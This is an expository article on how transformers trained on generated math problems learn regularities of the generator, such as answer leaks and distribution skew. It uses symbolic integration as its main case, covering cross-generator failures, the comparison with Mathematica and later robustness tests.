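# When models trained on synthetic problems learn the generator's method instead of the task

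## Problems generated with their answers, and what a model can learn from them

Synthetic training data are examples made by a computer program, called a generator, rather than written or collected by people. Researchers who train neural networks on mathematics, logic or planning depend on synthetic data because a generator can produce millions of problems, each with a correct answer. A network trained on one generator's output can become nearly perfect on that output and still fail on the same kind of problem from another source. When this happens, the network has learned some regularity of the generator: the form its problems take, the kinds it produces often, or the kinds it never produces.

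### Training on problem-answer pairs

The usual network for this work is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its sequence-to-sequence form has an encoder, which takes in the problem, and a decoder, which produces the answer one symbol, or token, at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, applied it to integrals and differential equations by treating solving a problem as a kind of translation. To turn formulas into sequences, they wrote each operator before its operands, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets.

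Training starts from random weights. For each pair, the model receives the problem and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer, given the tokens before it. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. After each batch of pairs, gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model is given no mathematical rules. Charton's lecture slides, *AI from generated data*, use the example of the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 10 and 32, where the input is + 1 0 + 3 2 and the output should be + 2. The model has to work out from such pairs alone what the digits stand for and how the output depends on the input.

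Lample and Charton trained on 20 to 40 million pairs for each of their tasks, and Charton, in *Computing the roots of polynomials*, used about 120 million. Even these are a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Lample and Charton's integrals, for example, are drawn from about 10³⁴ expressions. A model cannot memorise that many, so high accuracy on new problems means that it applies some rule, though not necessarily the one a mathematician would use.

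Newer projects often start from a language model that can already handle some mathematical notation. In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to find first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a dynamical system evolves. They still had to build a generator because verified examples are scarce.

### Forward and backward generation

Forward generation samples a problem at random and runs an existing solver on it. If the solver finds an answer, the problem and its answer go into the training set. Otherwise, the generator discards the problem and samples another. Backward generation samples an answer first, then constructs a problem with that answer.

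Integration problems are easier to generate backward. Integrating a random function is slow and often fails, but differentiating one is mechanical and always succeeds. A backward generator therefore creates a random function F, computes its derivative f, and records f as the problem and F as the answer, all without integration software.

The same trick can supply pairs for problems that nobody knows how to solve in general. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, used it for one such problem, finding Lyapunov functions, which certify that a dynamical system is stable. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses the method to make training data for language models. It starts from a correct solution in code and writes a problem in words to fit it.

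### Reading the roots or computing them

Alfarano and colleagues explain the main hazard of backward generation with a polynomial. The task is to find its real roots, the values of X at which it equals zero. The generator samples the roots 3, 5 and 7 and builds

P(X) = 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

The factors 2 and X² + 1 are never zero for real X, so they alter the polynomial without adding a real root. If the generator prints the problem in this form, the model need only copy the number in each of the last three brackets. It will reach perfect accuracy and will have learned nothing about roots. Multiplying out changes this. The last three brackets give X³ − 15X² + 71X − 105, where 15 is the sum of the roots, 71 is the sum of their products in pairs (15 + 21 + 35) and 105 is the product of all three. Multiplying by 2(X² + 1) then mixes these numbers with one another:

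P(X) = 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

The roots are the same, but a model can no longer copy them and has to compute them. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) studies the task of recovering the simple polynomials from which a larger one is composed. Its backward generator also ends by substituting, expanding and collecting terms.

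The expanded form still contains information about the roots. Any integer root of a polynomial with integer coefficients divides the constant term, so here one could try the divisors of 210. This theorem holds for every such polynomial, however it was produced, so a model that used it would be doing mathematics. By contrast, the rule "all real roots are whole numbers" is true of everything this generator makes if it samples only whole-number roots, but false of X² − 2. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which gives right answers on the training distribution but does not solve the task in general.

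In Charton's root-finding experiment, the generator drew roots evenly from −10 to 10, turned about half of them into complex pairs, multiplied out the polynomial, and gave the model its coefficients to three significant digits. After 120 million examples of degrees 3 to 6, the best model placed every root within 5% of its true value for 61.3% of test polynomials, and at least one root for 97.2%. It found all the roots for 86.1% of polynomials of degree 3 but only 36.5% of those of degree 6. The test polynomials came from the same generator, so these figures hold for polynomials whose roots are spread evenly over that range. A generator that sampled coefficients would produce a different mix of polynomials. For instance, six real roots between −10 and 10 have a sum of at most 60 but a product of up to a million, so the sizes of the coefficients are related in a way that independently sampled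 coefficients would not be.

### Scoring the answers

Many problems have several correct answers, or one answer that can be written in many ways, so comparing a model's output with a stored reference would mark some correct answers wrong. Researchers instead use a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer directly. For an integral, the verifier differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the function in the problem.

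A verifier also makes it reasonable to accept several guesses. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial answers at each step, where k is the beam size, and ends with k complete candidates. Lample and Charton count a problem as solved if any candidate passes the check. On second-order differential equations, their model's accuracy rose from 43.0% at beam size 1 to 81.2% at beam size 50, so a score means little without its beam size. Some verifiers fail to return a result in some cases. Alfarano and colleagues count those cases as wrong, which may make their reported accuracies slightly too low.

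In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on unseen problems from the generator that made the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on problems from a different distribution. The most useful OOD test for generated data is the cross-generator test, which trains a model on one generator's problems and tests it on another's for the same task. The two accuracies can differ greatly. Lample and Charton's forward and backward integration models scored above 95% in distribution but below 30% on each other's test sets.

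The gap is an example of what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls shortcut learning. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from another. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, and the network learns the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the training pictures equally well, so no test on similar pictures can reveal which of them the network relies on. Such regularities in photographs often come from the world (cows tend to stand on grass), but many of those in generated problems come from the generator's code, so a researcher can look for the cause there and change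 it.

### What a perfectly trained model would learn

A little probability shows how much of the trouble to expect from the generator's distribution as such, and how much from imperfect learning. Suppose a backward generator draws an answer y with probability p(y) and then a problem x with probability q(x|y). The problem x turns up with total probability

m(x) = Σ p(y) q(x|y), summed over all answers y.

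By Bayes' rule, when x does turn up, the answer attached to it is y with probability

p(y|x) = p(y) q(x|y) / m(x).

Cross-entropy training pushes the model toward exactly this quantity. If r(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, its expected loss is the sum over all x of m(x) times the sum over y of −p(y|x) log r(y|x). For each x, the inner sum is smallest when r(y|x) equals p(y|x), and any departure adds a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves this in a more general setting, where the input includes a whole dataset. Provided the model can represent p(y|x), its loss is lowest when r(y|x) equals p(y|x) wherever that is defined. Real transformers can come close. In *Universal priors* (2026), a pretrained transformer stayed very near the exact Bayes estimator on data from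 its training distribution, and *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) reports samples much like those of a standard but slower statistical method.

Now suppose each problem has exactly one correct answer, as when the task is to list all the roots of a polynomial in increasing order. Then q(x|y) is zero for every y except the right one, so the sum has a single term and p(y|x) equals 1 for the right answer, whatever p and q are. The ideal target for x is therefore the same under every generator that can produce x. A perfectly trained model would pass any cross-generator test on problems its own generator covers, so a failure on those problems comes from what the model learned from finite data.

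The generator still matters in this case, through the weight m(x). A mistake on a problem that turns up once in a billion draws adds almost nothing to the loss, and the problem may never occur in training. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common but badly where test inputs are common.

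In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) work out when the problem fades with more data. They assume that p(y|x) is the same in training and testing and that the model class contains it. Ordinary maximum likelihood on the training distribution (minimising cross-entropy) is then the best possible method up to a constant factor. Its excess loss on the test distribution is of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much one training or test example, respectively, reveals about the model's parameters. The trace is large when test problems depend on parameters that training problems reveal little about, and more training examples are then needed to keep the excess loss small. The main theorem also assumes that the loss has a single minimum,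 which is not guaranteed for transformers, so the result shows only what could happen in the best case.

Experiments suggest that a model can learn the wrong rule from problems whose answers are all correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, constructed weights with which BERT, an early transformer language model, solves every problem in a small domain of logic. They then trained BERT on problems from one of two generators that each cover the whole domain, and it failed to generalize to problems from the other. BERT could represent the correct rule, which agreed with all the training data, but training led it to a different one.

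When a problem has several valid answers, the ideal target can depend on how the generator chooses among them. Suppose a model is shown (X − 3)(X − 5) in expanded form and must name one root. The generator draws the answer y first, then draws a second root evenly from the whole numbers 1 to 10. If it draws 3 and 5 equally often as answers, the ideal target gives each a probability of one half. If it draws 3 three times as often as 5, the target gives three quarters to 3 and one quarter to 5. Schölkopf and colleagues expect this kind of dependence in general when the quantity to predict is the cause of the input. A system can also have infinitely many valid Lyapunov functions. Alfarano and colleagues give the example of ẋ₀ = −x₀ and ẋ₁ = −x₁, for which a₀x₀² + a₁x₁² is correct for every positive a₀ and a₁.

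A verifier that accepts any valid answer limits the harm from this dependence. Every pair in the training data is correct, so a model that matched the distribution of answers exactly would give only valid ones and pass the check under either generator. Learning is still harder, because the model trains on an arbitrary choice among valid answers. Charton tested a similar case by listing a polynomial's roots in random order, which allows up to n! outputs at degree n. Accuracy hardly changed at degrees 3 and 4, but fell from 36.5% to 31.7% at degree 6.

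### Four faults in generated data

An answer leak is a trace of the answer that the generator's method of construction leaves in the written problem. The factored polynomial is the most obvious case. Other leaks can be much harder to see, and Alfarano and colleagues had to design their Lyapunov generator so that a telltale factor would never appear in its equations. More data from a leaking generator makes the problem worse, because each new example reinforces the shortcut, so the generator has to be changed to write its problems differently.

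Distribution skew is a generator's tendency to produce some kinds of problem far more often than others. Charton's GCD experiments show it almost in isolation, because the generator draws two numbers first and then computes their GCD, which it can do for every pair. The numbers are drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, so a GCD of k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and about 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1. With numbers written in base 31, the model's accuracy levelled off at around 61%, while in base 30 it reached 94.6% after 45 million examples. Yet the predictions showed that the models had learned only a few divisors. In base 2, the model predicts the GCD from the number of zeros that both numbers end with. For 60 and 56, written 111100 and 111000, this correctly gives 4. For 28 and 14, written 11100 and 1110, it gives 2, but the GCD is 14.

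Charton then drew the training numbers so that small ones were as common as large ones, and evened out the answers in a similar way. The models learned many more divisors, including all primes up to 53, even though the labels had already been correct and only the frequencies had changed. Backward generators have a built-in skew because they control the distribution of answers, which then determines the distribution of problems. Zhong and colleagues write that the distribution of their own data is "induced by the sampling process", and warn that it may under-represent some families of equations.

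A generator may also be unable to produce the harder problems at all. Unlike with skew, drawing more examples never supplies the missing problems, because m(x) is zero for them. For example, if a generator makes polynomials only from whole-number roots, trying the divisors of the constant term solves all of them, so a model never needs the numerical methods that most polynomials require. NP-hard problems are a large class for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves, under a standard assumption, that every fast generator for these problems is restricted to an easier subset.

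Forward generation is also limited, because its training set can contain only problems that the solver can solve. Formulas for the roots of a polynomial exist up to degree 4, and Abel and Galois proved that no general formula in radicals exists beyond that. A forward generator that relied on those formulas could not produce training examples with polynomials of degree 5. The solvers available to Alfarano and colleagues could handle only small polynomial systems, so their forward datasets contain only systems of two or three equations. The remedy is a stronger solver, or a backward generator for the problems the solver cannot solve.

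Any of these faults can produce a low cross-generator score, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause. For example, a root-finding model trained on backward data might get 20% on polynomials from a forward generator. It may have learned to copy roots that were visible in the training problems but aren't in the new ones. It may have learned to compute roots, but only for the sizes of coefficient that were common in training. Or its training data may have contained only whole-number roots. A single generator can have more than one of these faults. Too little training data can also produce a low score. Alfarano and colleagues suggest the small size of their forward training sets as a possible reason why models trained on them did poorly on backward problems.

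Telling the causes apart requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Rewriting the test problems in an equivalent form, such as by multiplying out the brackets, exposes a leak because the problems and their frequencies stay the same. To test for skew, a researcher can retrain the model on data in which the rare kinds of problem are more common, as Charton did for the GCD. To test for the two restrictions, a researcher can sort the test problems by whether the training generator could have produced them, or by whether its solver can solve them, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

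## Symbolic integration: three data generators and the failures between them

Integrating a function f symbolically means finding a formula F whose derivative is f. In December 2019 Lample and Charton trained transformers to do this using data from three generators, then tested each model on problems from the other generators. *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), a study of models trained on matrix problems, credits them with being the first to stress how much the choice of generator matters.

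### Expressions as trees

A formula can be drawn as a tree, with operators and functions where the branches divide and numbers and variables at the leaves. In 3x² + cos(2x) − 1, the subtraction is at the top, with the sum 3x² + cos(2x) on one side below it and the number 1 on the other. Read from the top down, operators first, the tree becomes the sequence

− + × 3 pow x 2 cos × 2 x 1

where "pow" means "to the power of". Each integer takes a token for its sign and one for each digit, so this formula is 16 tokens long.

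All three generators start from random trees. Lample and Charton count the possible trees and use the counts to set the sampling probabilities, so every shape of a given size is equally likely. The more obvious method, deciding at each node whether to stop or branch, makes deep or lopsided trees too often. The generated expressions have up to 15 operators, chosen from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions (exponential, logarithm, square root, and the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions with their inverses). Each leaf is x or a non-zero integer from −5 to 5.

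### The three generators

The forward generator draws a random function and integrates it with SymPy, an open-source computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas exactly). For x(x + 4)/(x + 2), the integral is x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2), and the generator adds the pair to the dataset. It discards functions such as exp(x²), whose integral can't be written with the usual functions, and any function whose integral SymPy fails to find.

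The backward generator draws the integral. If it draws x tan²(x), it differentiates and simplifies to get the problem tan(x)(tan(x) + 2x/cos²(x)). But it almost never produces a problem as simple as x³ sin(x). For that, the generator would have to draw the integral

−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x),

which has 15 operators. Factoring shortens it to 3(x² − 2) sin(x) + x(6 − x²) cos(x), but this still takes 12 operators, one of them to build the number 6 from smaller integers. By Lample and Charton's counting formula, there are about 10²⁷ expressions with 12 operators. Even if several thousand of them are rearrangements of this one, 40 million draws have practically no chance of hitting any. As a problem, x³ sin(x) takes only four operators, and a forward generator will draw many functions like it.

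The third generator fills this gap with integration by parts, the rule that ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. It draws F and G at random, computes f and g, and checks whether the dataset already contains the integral of fG. Suppose it draws F = x and G = sin(x). Then f = 1 and g = cos(x), so fG is sin(x), whose integral, −cos(x), is already in the dataset. The rule gives x sin(x) + cos(x) as the integral of x cos(x), and the generator adds this new pair to the dataset. Later draws can build on it, raising the power of x by one each time, so the generator can reach functions such as x¹⁰ sin(x) without integration software.

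The three datasets differ greatly in the lengths of their problems and answers, measured here in tokens:

| Generator | Pairs | Mean problem | Mean answer | Longest problem | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 | 69 | 508 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 | 450 | 75 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 | 226 | 206 |

Forward problems and backward answers have similar lengths because both come directly from the random-tree sampler. The other half of each pair is calculated from the sampled formula and is usually longer. Differentiating a product or a nested function adds terms and factors, and integrating x³ sin(x) turns one term into four. The backward generator therefore produces long problems with short answers, and the forward generator produces short problems with long answers.

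### Results across generators

Lample and Charton trained the same kind of six-layer transformer on four combinations of the data and tested each model on held-out problems from all three generators. The table gives the percentage solved at beam size 50.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
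| Backward + by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained model is almost perfect on functions with dozens of symbols, yet fails on simple ones like x⁵ sin(x). With a single guess, the forward-trained model solved 10.9% of backward problems and the backward-trained model solved 18.9% of forward problems. Allowing 50 guesses helped only a little, so for most of the problems that the models failed with one guess, none of the 50 candidates was a correct integral.

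Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, repeated the comparison with much less data (one million training pairs per generator) and a single guess per problem. Their forward-trained transformer solved 79.4% of forward problems and 6.9% of backward ones, and their backward-trained transformer solved 83.4% of backward problems and 9.3% of forward ones. The gap remained when they started from a model that had already learned to translate English into Romanian. The forward-trained and backward-trained models' accuracy rose to 87.4% and 92.2% respectively on their own generator's problems, but only to 7.3% and 12.8% on the other's.

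Adding by-parts pairs to the backward data raised accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%. This is still a cross-generator result, because neither of the training generators uses SymPy. The 94.3% in the last row is not a cross-generator result, because that model also trained on forward data. It shows that one network can learn all three kinds of problem, but not how well it would do on a fourth. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) later found that a model trained on all three kinds often failed on slightly altered versions of problems it had solved.

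### Is length the cause?

Lample and Charton attribute the failures to length. A model trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is wrong for most forward problems, and a model trained on forward data learns that integration tends to lengthen them. They argue that the apparent failure to generalise "is in fact a consequence of data generation", which more varied training data can correct.

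Work on other tasks makes this plausible. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers on simple string editing and on translation, and accuracy dropped sharply on sequences whose lengths differed from those in training. The models tended to write outputs of the lengths they had seen, whatever the input required. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), transformers that had learned to copy strings failed almost completely as soon as the strings exceeded the training limit. They copied correctly at first but stopped too early. The length differences between the integration datasets could cause both problems. No answer in the backward data is longer than 75 tokens, while forward answers run to 508. But the average backward problem is slightly longer than the longest forward problem.

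Further experiments would be needed to show that length causes the failures in integration. The simplest is to examine the wrong answers. If length is the cause, the backward-trained model's wrong answers to forward problems should mostly be too short. A researcher could also sort the forward test problems by length and check whether the model does well when the problem and its integral both have lengths common in its training data. The most direct test is to select pairs from the two generators so that the lengths of problems and answers match, then train on one selection and test on the other. Whether the gap closed would show whether length was the cause.

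Lample and Charton report none of these experiments. Their evidence is a plot of the length distributions and the improvement from mixing the datasets. But mixing adds new kinds of function as well as new lengths, so it cannot separate their effects. The forward-trained model's 88.9% on by-parts problems is ambiguous for the same reason. By-parts problems are about as short as forward problems, but they are also more likely to be products such as x³ sinh(x), which backward data rarely contain. Charton later cited this result to argue that a model can generalise to a new distribution if it is "not too far" from the training one.

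Models trained only on by-parts data partly test whether the failures depend on integration lengthening or shortening expressions. Lample and Charton describe integration by parts as leaving the average length unchanged, but by their own figures the answer is on average 2.0 times as long as the problem, compared with 2.7 times for forward data and 0.4 times for backward data. If the change in length is what matters, a by-parts model should do badly on backward problems. In the rerun by Noorbakhsh and colleagues, it solved 20.5% of them, though that is still three times the forward-trained model's score. But a by-parts model released with the original code, trained on about 23 million pairs from a slightly different version of the dataset, solved 85.5% with ten guesses, while its forward-trained counterpart solved 16.1%. Integration usually lengthens expressions in both released models' training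 data, so that tendency alone cannot explain the fivefold difference. The by-parts data include some long problems, up to 226 tokens, which may have helped. It may also have helped that by-parts answers contain the randomly drawn product FG, which could make them resemble backward answers.

There are also differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with length. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, give the example of 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x). Its derivative is

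−1/(x log²(x)) − 2/(x log³(x)).

Differentiating has raised each power of log(x) in the denominators by one, so no term has log(x) to the first power. The term 1/(x log(x)) appears only if the integral also contains log(log(x)), which a random generator seldom adds to an expression of this kind. Backward data therefore contain few functions, of any length, that combine 1/(x log(x)) with terms that have higher powers of log(x) in the denominator. The data might even leak the answer, because the model could be relying on the fixed order in which a program writes the factors of a derivative, as Davis (2019) suggested in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*.

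Barket, England and Gerhard later built datasets with better-balanced lengths. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025), they used the data to train models that choose among the integration methods of Maple, a commercial computer algebra system. The results therefore don't show whether balanced lengths would close the gap between forward and backward data.

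The failures do come from differences between the datasets, probably including length, but that doesn't mean the models generalise well. A function has only one integral, apart from an added constant and the way it is written, so the correct rule is the same under every generator. The backward generator can't produce some forward problems because their integrals are too long to write with 15 operators. But it can produce x³ sin(x), whose integral only just fits that limit and follows from rules that also apply to the 40 million pairs in the training set. A model that had learned to integrate from those pairs would solve it.

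### Going beyond SymPy

SymPy solves just 30% of the backward test set, so the forward generator would have discarded the other 70%. The forward-trained model, at 17.2%, solves fewer backward problems than SymPy does. Yet Lample and Charton found that it could sometimes integrate functions that SymPy could not. One of them is

1 + 2 cos(2x)/√(sin²(2x) + 1),

whose integral is x + sinh⁻¹(sin(2x)). For any function u, the derivative of sinh⁻¹(u) is u′/√(u² + 1), and here u is sin(2x). A model that has met this pattern with simpler functions in place of u may recognise it again here, even though SymPy's own methods miss it.

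These successes show that the model is not just reproducing SymPy's procedure, which it never saw because the training pairs contain only problems and final answers. The integrals SymPy fails on are also not always harder than the ones it solves. Many of its methods look for particular forms, so it can miss a function that closely resembles one it solves, and a model that has learned the general pattern can solve both.

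These functions do not show that the model is the better integrator. Lample and Charton give examples of them but no count, and the 17.2% score allows the model 50 guesses per problem. The restriction to solvable problems still does harm, since a model trained on backward data solves 99.7% of the same test set.

In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) measured a clearer case of a model outperforming the solver it learned from. They ran random functions through SymPy's step-by-step integration module and trained a small transformer on the steps. At each step, the model chooses a rule, such as a substitution, and the part of the expression to apply it to. A separate program then does the algebra, so the model cannot make arithmetic errors. On 10,000 held-out problems, the model solved 87.3%, against 83.3% for the SymPy module, and explored about half as many intermediate expressions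 per solution. One function the SymPy module missed was 1/cos(x), which isn't hard to integrate but isn't covered by the module's rules.

Some of this gain may come from the data. Ünsal and colleagues also used integration by parts to build new problems from SymPy's solutions, so the training set may have included functions that SymPy cannot integrate directly. Even so, the result is stronger evidence than a list of examples, because it compares the model and the solver on the same problems. The 2019 model also had to infer whole integrals from SymPy's pairs of functions and their integrals, while the 2024 model learned from SymPy when to use each rule and left the calculation to exact software.

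### Comparison with computer algebra systems

The best-known claim in Lample and Charton's paper is that their model outperforms Mathematica, a leading commercial system. On 500 backward problems, the model solved 98.4% with one guess and 99.6% with 50. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. More time would not have closed the gap, since Mathematica reached only 84.6% with three minutes per problem and would have reached 86.2% even if it had solved every problem that timed out.

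The choice of test set explains much of the result. The researchers used backward problems because every forward problem is one that a computer algebra system has already solved. But the model had trained on tens of millions of similar examples from the same backward generator, while Mathematica's methods were built for integrals in general. On the forward test set, SymPy would score 100% by construction, and the backward-trained model scores 27.5%.

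Backward problems also have an unusual property that a model can exploit, which is that each has an integral with at most 15 operators, usually much shorter than the problem. One of the functions that defeated Mathematica was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x)/√(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

Its integral is only sin⁻¹(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The polynomial under the root equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and Mathematica finds the integral once the problem is written that way. The problem is hard because of the expanded form, which the generator produced by differentiating the answer and simplifying. The model had seen a great many short answers whose derivatives were expanded this way, and could learn to recover the answers. Mathematica's users have less reason to enter such functions, and Davis doubts that its developers gave them much priority.

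The scoring method also affects the comparison. A computer algebra system returns one answer or none, while the model can offer up to 50 candidates for checking. This makes little difference for integration, where the model did nearly as well with one guess, but it reverses the result for second-order differential equations. Mathematica solved 61.6% of those, and the model solved 40.8% with one guess but 81.0% with 50. Barket and colleagues also object that the scores treat timeouts and wrong answers as the same kind of failure, although only the transformers gave wrong answers.

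Computer algebra systems do far better on other test sets. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) made about 12,000 pairs by systematically multiplying elementary functions together. Mathematica solved 98.3% of the 2,425 pairs they kept for testing, and their best single network, trained on the rest, solved 98.8%. That is a lead of half a point, compared with more than 14 points on backward data. In *Func-JEPA* (2026), SymPy solved 99.3% of 300 test functions and all of 30 harder ones, while the learned solver solved 91.7% and 66.7%. SymPy solved 30% of the backward test set in 2019. It has had years of development since then, but the functions in the two test sets are also very different.

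## Symbolic integration: robustness tests and rebuilt training sets

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published his review in the same month as the original paper. He found the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". Apart from the one-sided test set, his main complaint is that whole classes of problem would never come from any of the three generators. The model never trained on them, and no test set made by the same generators could show how it handles them.

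### Davis's objections

One such class consists of simple functions written in a complicated form. Davis gives the example of sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x))), which equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts generators can't produce it, and the forward generator would almost never draw it. Lample and Charton also simplify the expressions they generate, turning sums like cos²(x) + sin²(x) into 1, to keep sequences short and to stop the model from learning to write x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 for x + 5. The model therefore gets no practice recognizing simple functions in complicated forms. Charton told Davis that the system didn't simplify test problems either and would have failed on this one. Davis thinks the fault is easy to repair, either by running a simplifier first or by adding to the generator an "uglifier" that makes simple expressions complicated.

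Davis also points out that the model always gives an answer. If someone slightly changes a backward problem, the new function almost certainly has no elementary integral (one written with the usual functions), but the model will give one anyway. Lample and Charton reply that the verifier rejects wrong candidates, and they acknowledge that the guarantee of correctness comes from this outside software. Davis answers that the check can be hard, because it must decide whether two complicated expressions are equal, and no algorithm can do that in every case. The check usually works in practice, so the objection applies more to the model alone than to the model and verifier together.

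In the comparison with Mathematica, the two systems also had different sets of possible answers. Mathematica can answer with special functions, such as Bessel functions, which have standard names but aren't elementary. The model could use only elementary functions, and every test problem had an elementary solution. Lample and Charton put Mathematica at a further disadvantage by counting any answer containing special functions as no solution. However, their model can't write the integral of 1/(x² + a²), a standard calculus exercise, because its integration problems contain no letter except x.

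The original paper does not address two further points. None of the datasets contains a sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward problem, so nobody knew whether the model could integrate one. Nobody knew, either, whether the model relied on the order in which the software writes the factors of a derivative. The closest evidence on this second point is a differential equation for which the model's ten best candidate solutions were all correct but written differently. This shows that the model can write correct answers in different forms, but Davis was asking whether it can handle problems written in different forms.

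### Small changes to solved problems

Welleck and colleagues tested several of these doubts. They used the released model trained on all three kinds of data. With ten guesses per problem, it solved 95.6% of the forward test problems and more than 99% of the other two kinds. They then gave it problems that closely resembled ones it could solve.

One of these was 26x⁴². To integrate a power of x, one raises the exponent by one and divides by the new exponent. The model correctly answered (26/43)x⁴³. For 88x⁴², it incorrectly answered 8x⁴³, whose derivative is 344x⁴². Its answer for 53x⁴² was also wrong: (x⁴⁴ + x)/x, which simplifies to x⁴³ + 1 and has the derivative 43x⁴². The three problems differ only in their coefficients, and the model had often seen numbers of that size. In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, 99.4% of the positive integers were between 1 and 100.

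Welleck and colleagues repeated this with coefficients k₁ and k₂ drawn at random from that range. The table shows the percentage of problems for which all of the model's guesses were wrong.

| Function | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ log(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
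| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

The two functions without failures need almost no arithmetic. The integral of k₁ log(k₂x) is k₁x(log(k₂x) − 1), so the model only has to copy the coefficients into the right places, and to integrate k₁x it only has to halve k₁. The other functions require dividing by 43 or by k₂. The model often gets the form of these integrals right but the coefficient wrong. For example, it gave (1/17) sin(83x) for the integral of 17 cos(83x), which is (17/83) sin(83x).

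The model was also fragile on more complicated problems. Welleck and colleagues took validation problems that it had solved and multiplied each by a whole number from 1 to 100. Allowed one guess per problem, the model failed on 16.3% of the new problems. Adding log(x) to a solved problem caused failure in 5.3% of cases, and adding exp(x) in 3.3%.

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. The model integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answered x²⁰⁵/205. It failed on 84.9% of such pairs with one guess and on 70.8% with 50 guesses. This test is harsh because the exponents ran up to 1,000 and numbers above 100 are rare in the training data. A fairer test used sums of validation problems that the model had solved. It failed on 15.0% of sums of two, 43.6% of sums of three and 79.2%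 of sums of four.

Welleck and colleagues limited each part to 20 tokens so that the sums would be no longer than the problems in training. But this doesn't control the length of the answers. A sum of four parts can have 83 tokens, which is longer than any forward problem, and its integral may well exceed 75 tokens, which no backward answer does. So the failures on sums of four could come partly from an unfamiliar combination of problem and answer lengths. Sums of two have at most 41 tokens, and such lengths are common in training, so their 15% failure rate is harder to explain this way.

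Accuracy fell steadily as expressions grew beyond the sizes used in training. Welleck and colleagues made larger expressions with the original sampling method. With one guess per problem, the model failed on 1.6% of expressions with up to 15 operators, the limit in training, 17.2% of those with 25, and 59.2% of those with 35.

### Searching for failures

Welleck and colleagues also wrote a genetic algorithm, SAGGA, that finds failures automatically. It starts from a few seed problems and randomly alters their expression trees, for example by changing a number or replacing an operator. It then runs the model on each new problem and gives a positive score only to those the model fails on. The score can also favour short problems, or problems close to ones the model has solved. SAGGA saves the highest scorers, groups the candidates by similarity, and uses the best of each group as the next seeds,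 so that the search doesn't narrow to one kind of failure. It stops when it has collected a set number of failures, such as 1,000. Because it keeps only failures, it shows what kinds occur but not how often the model fails.

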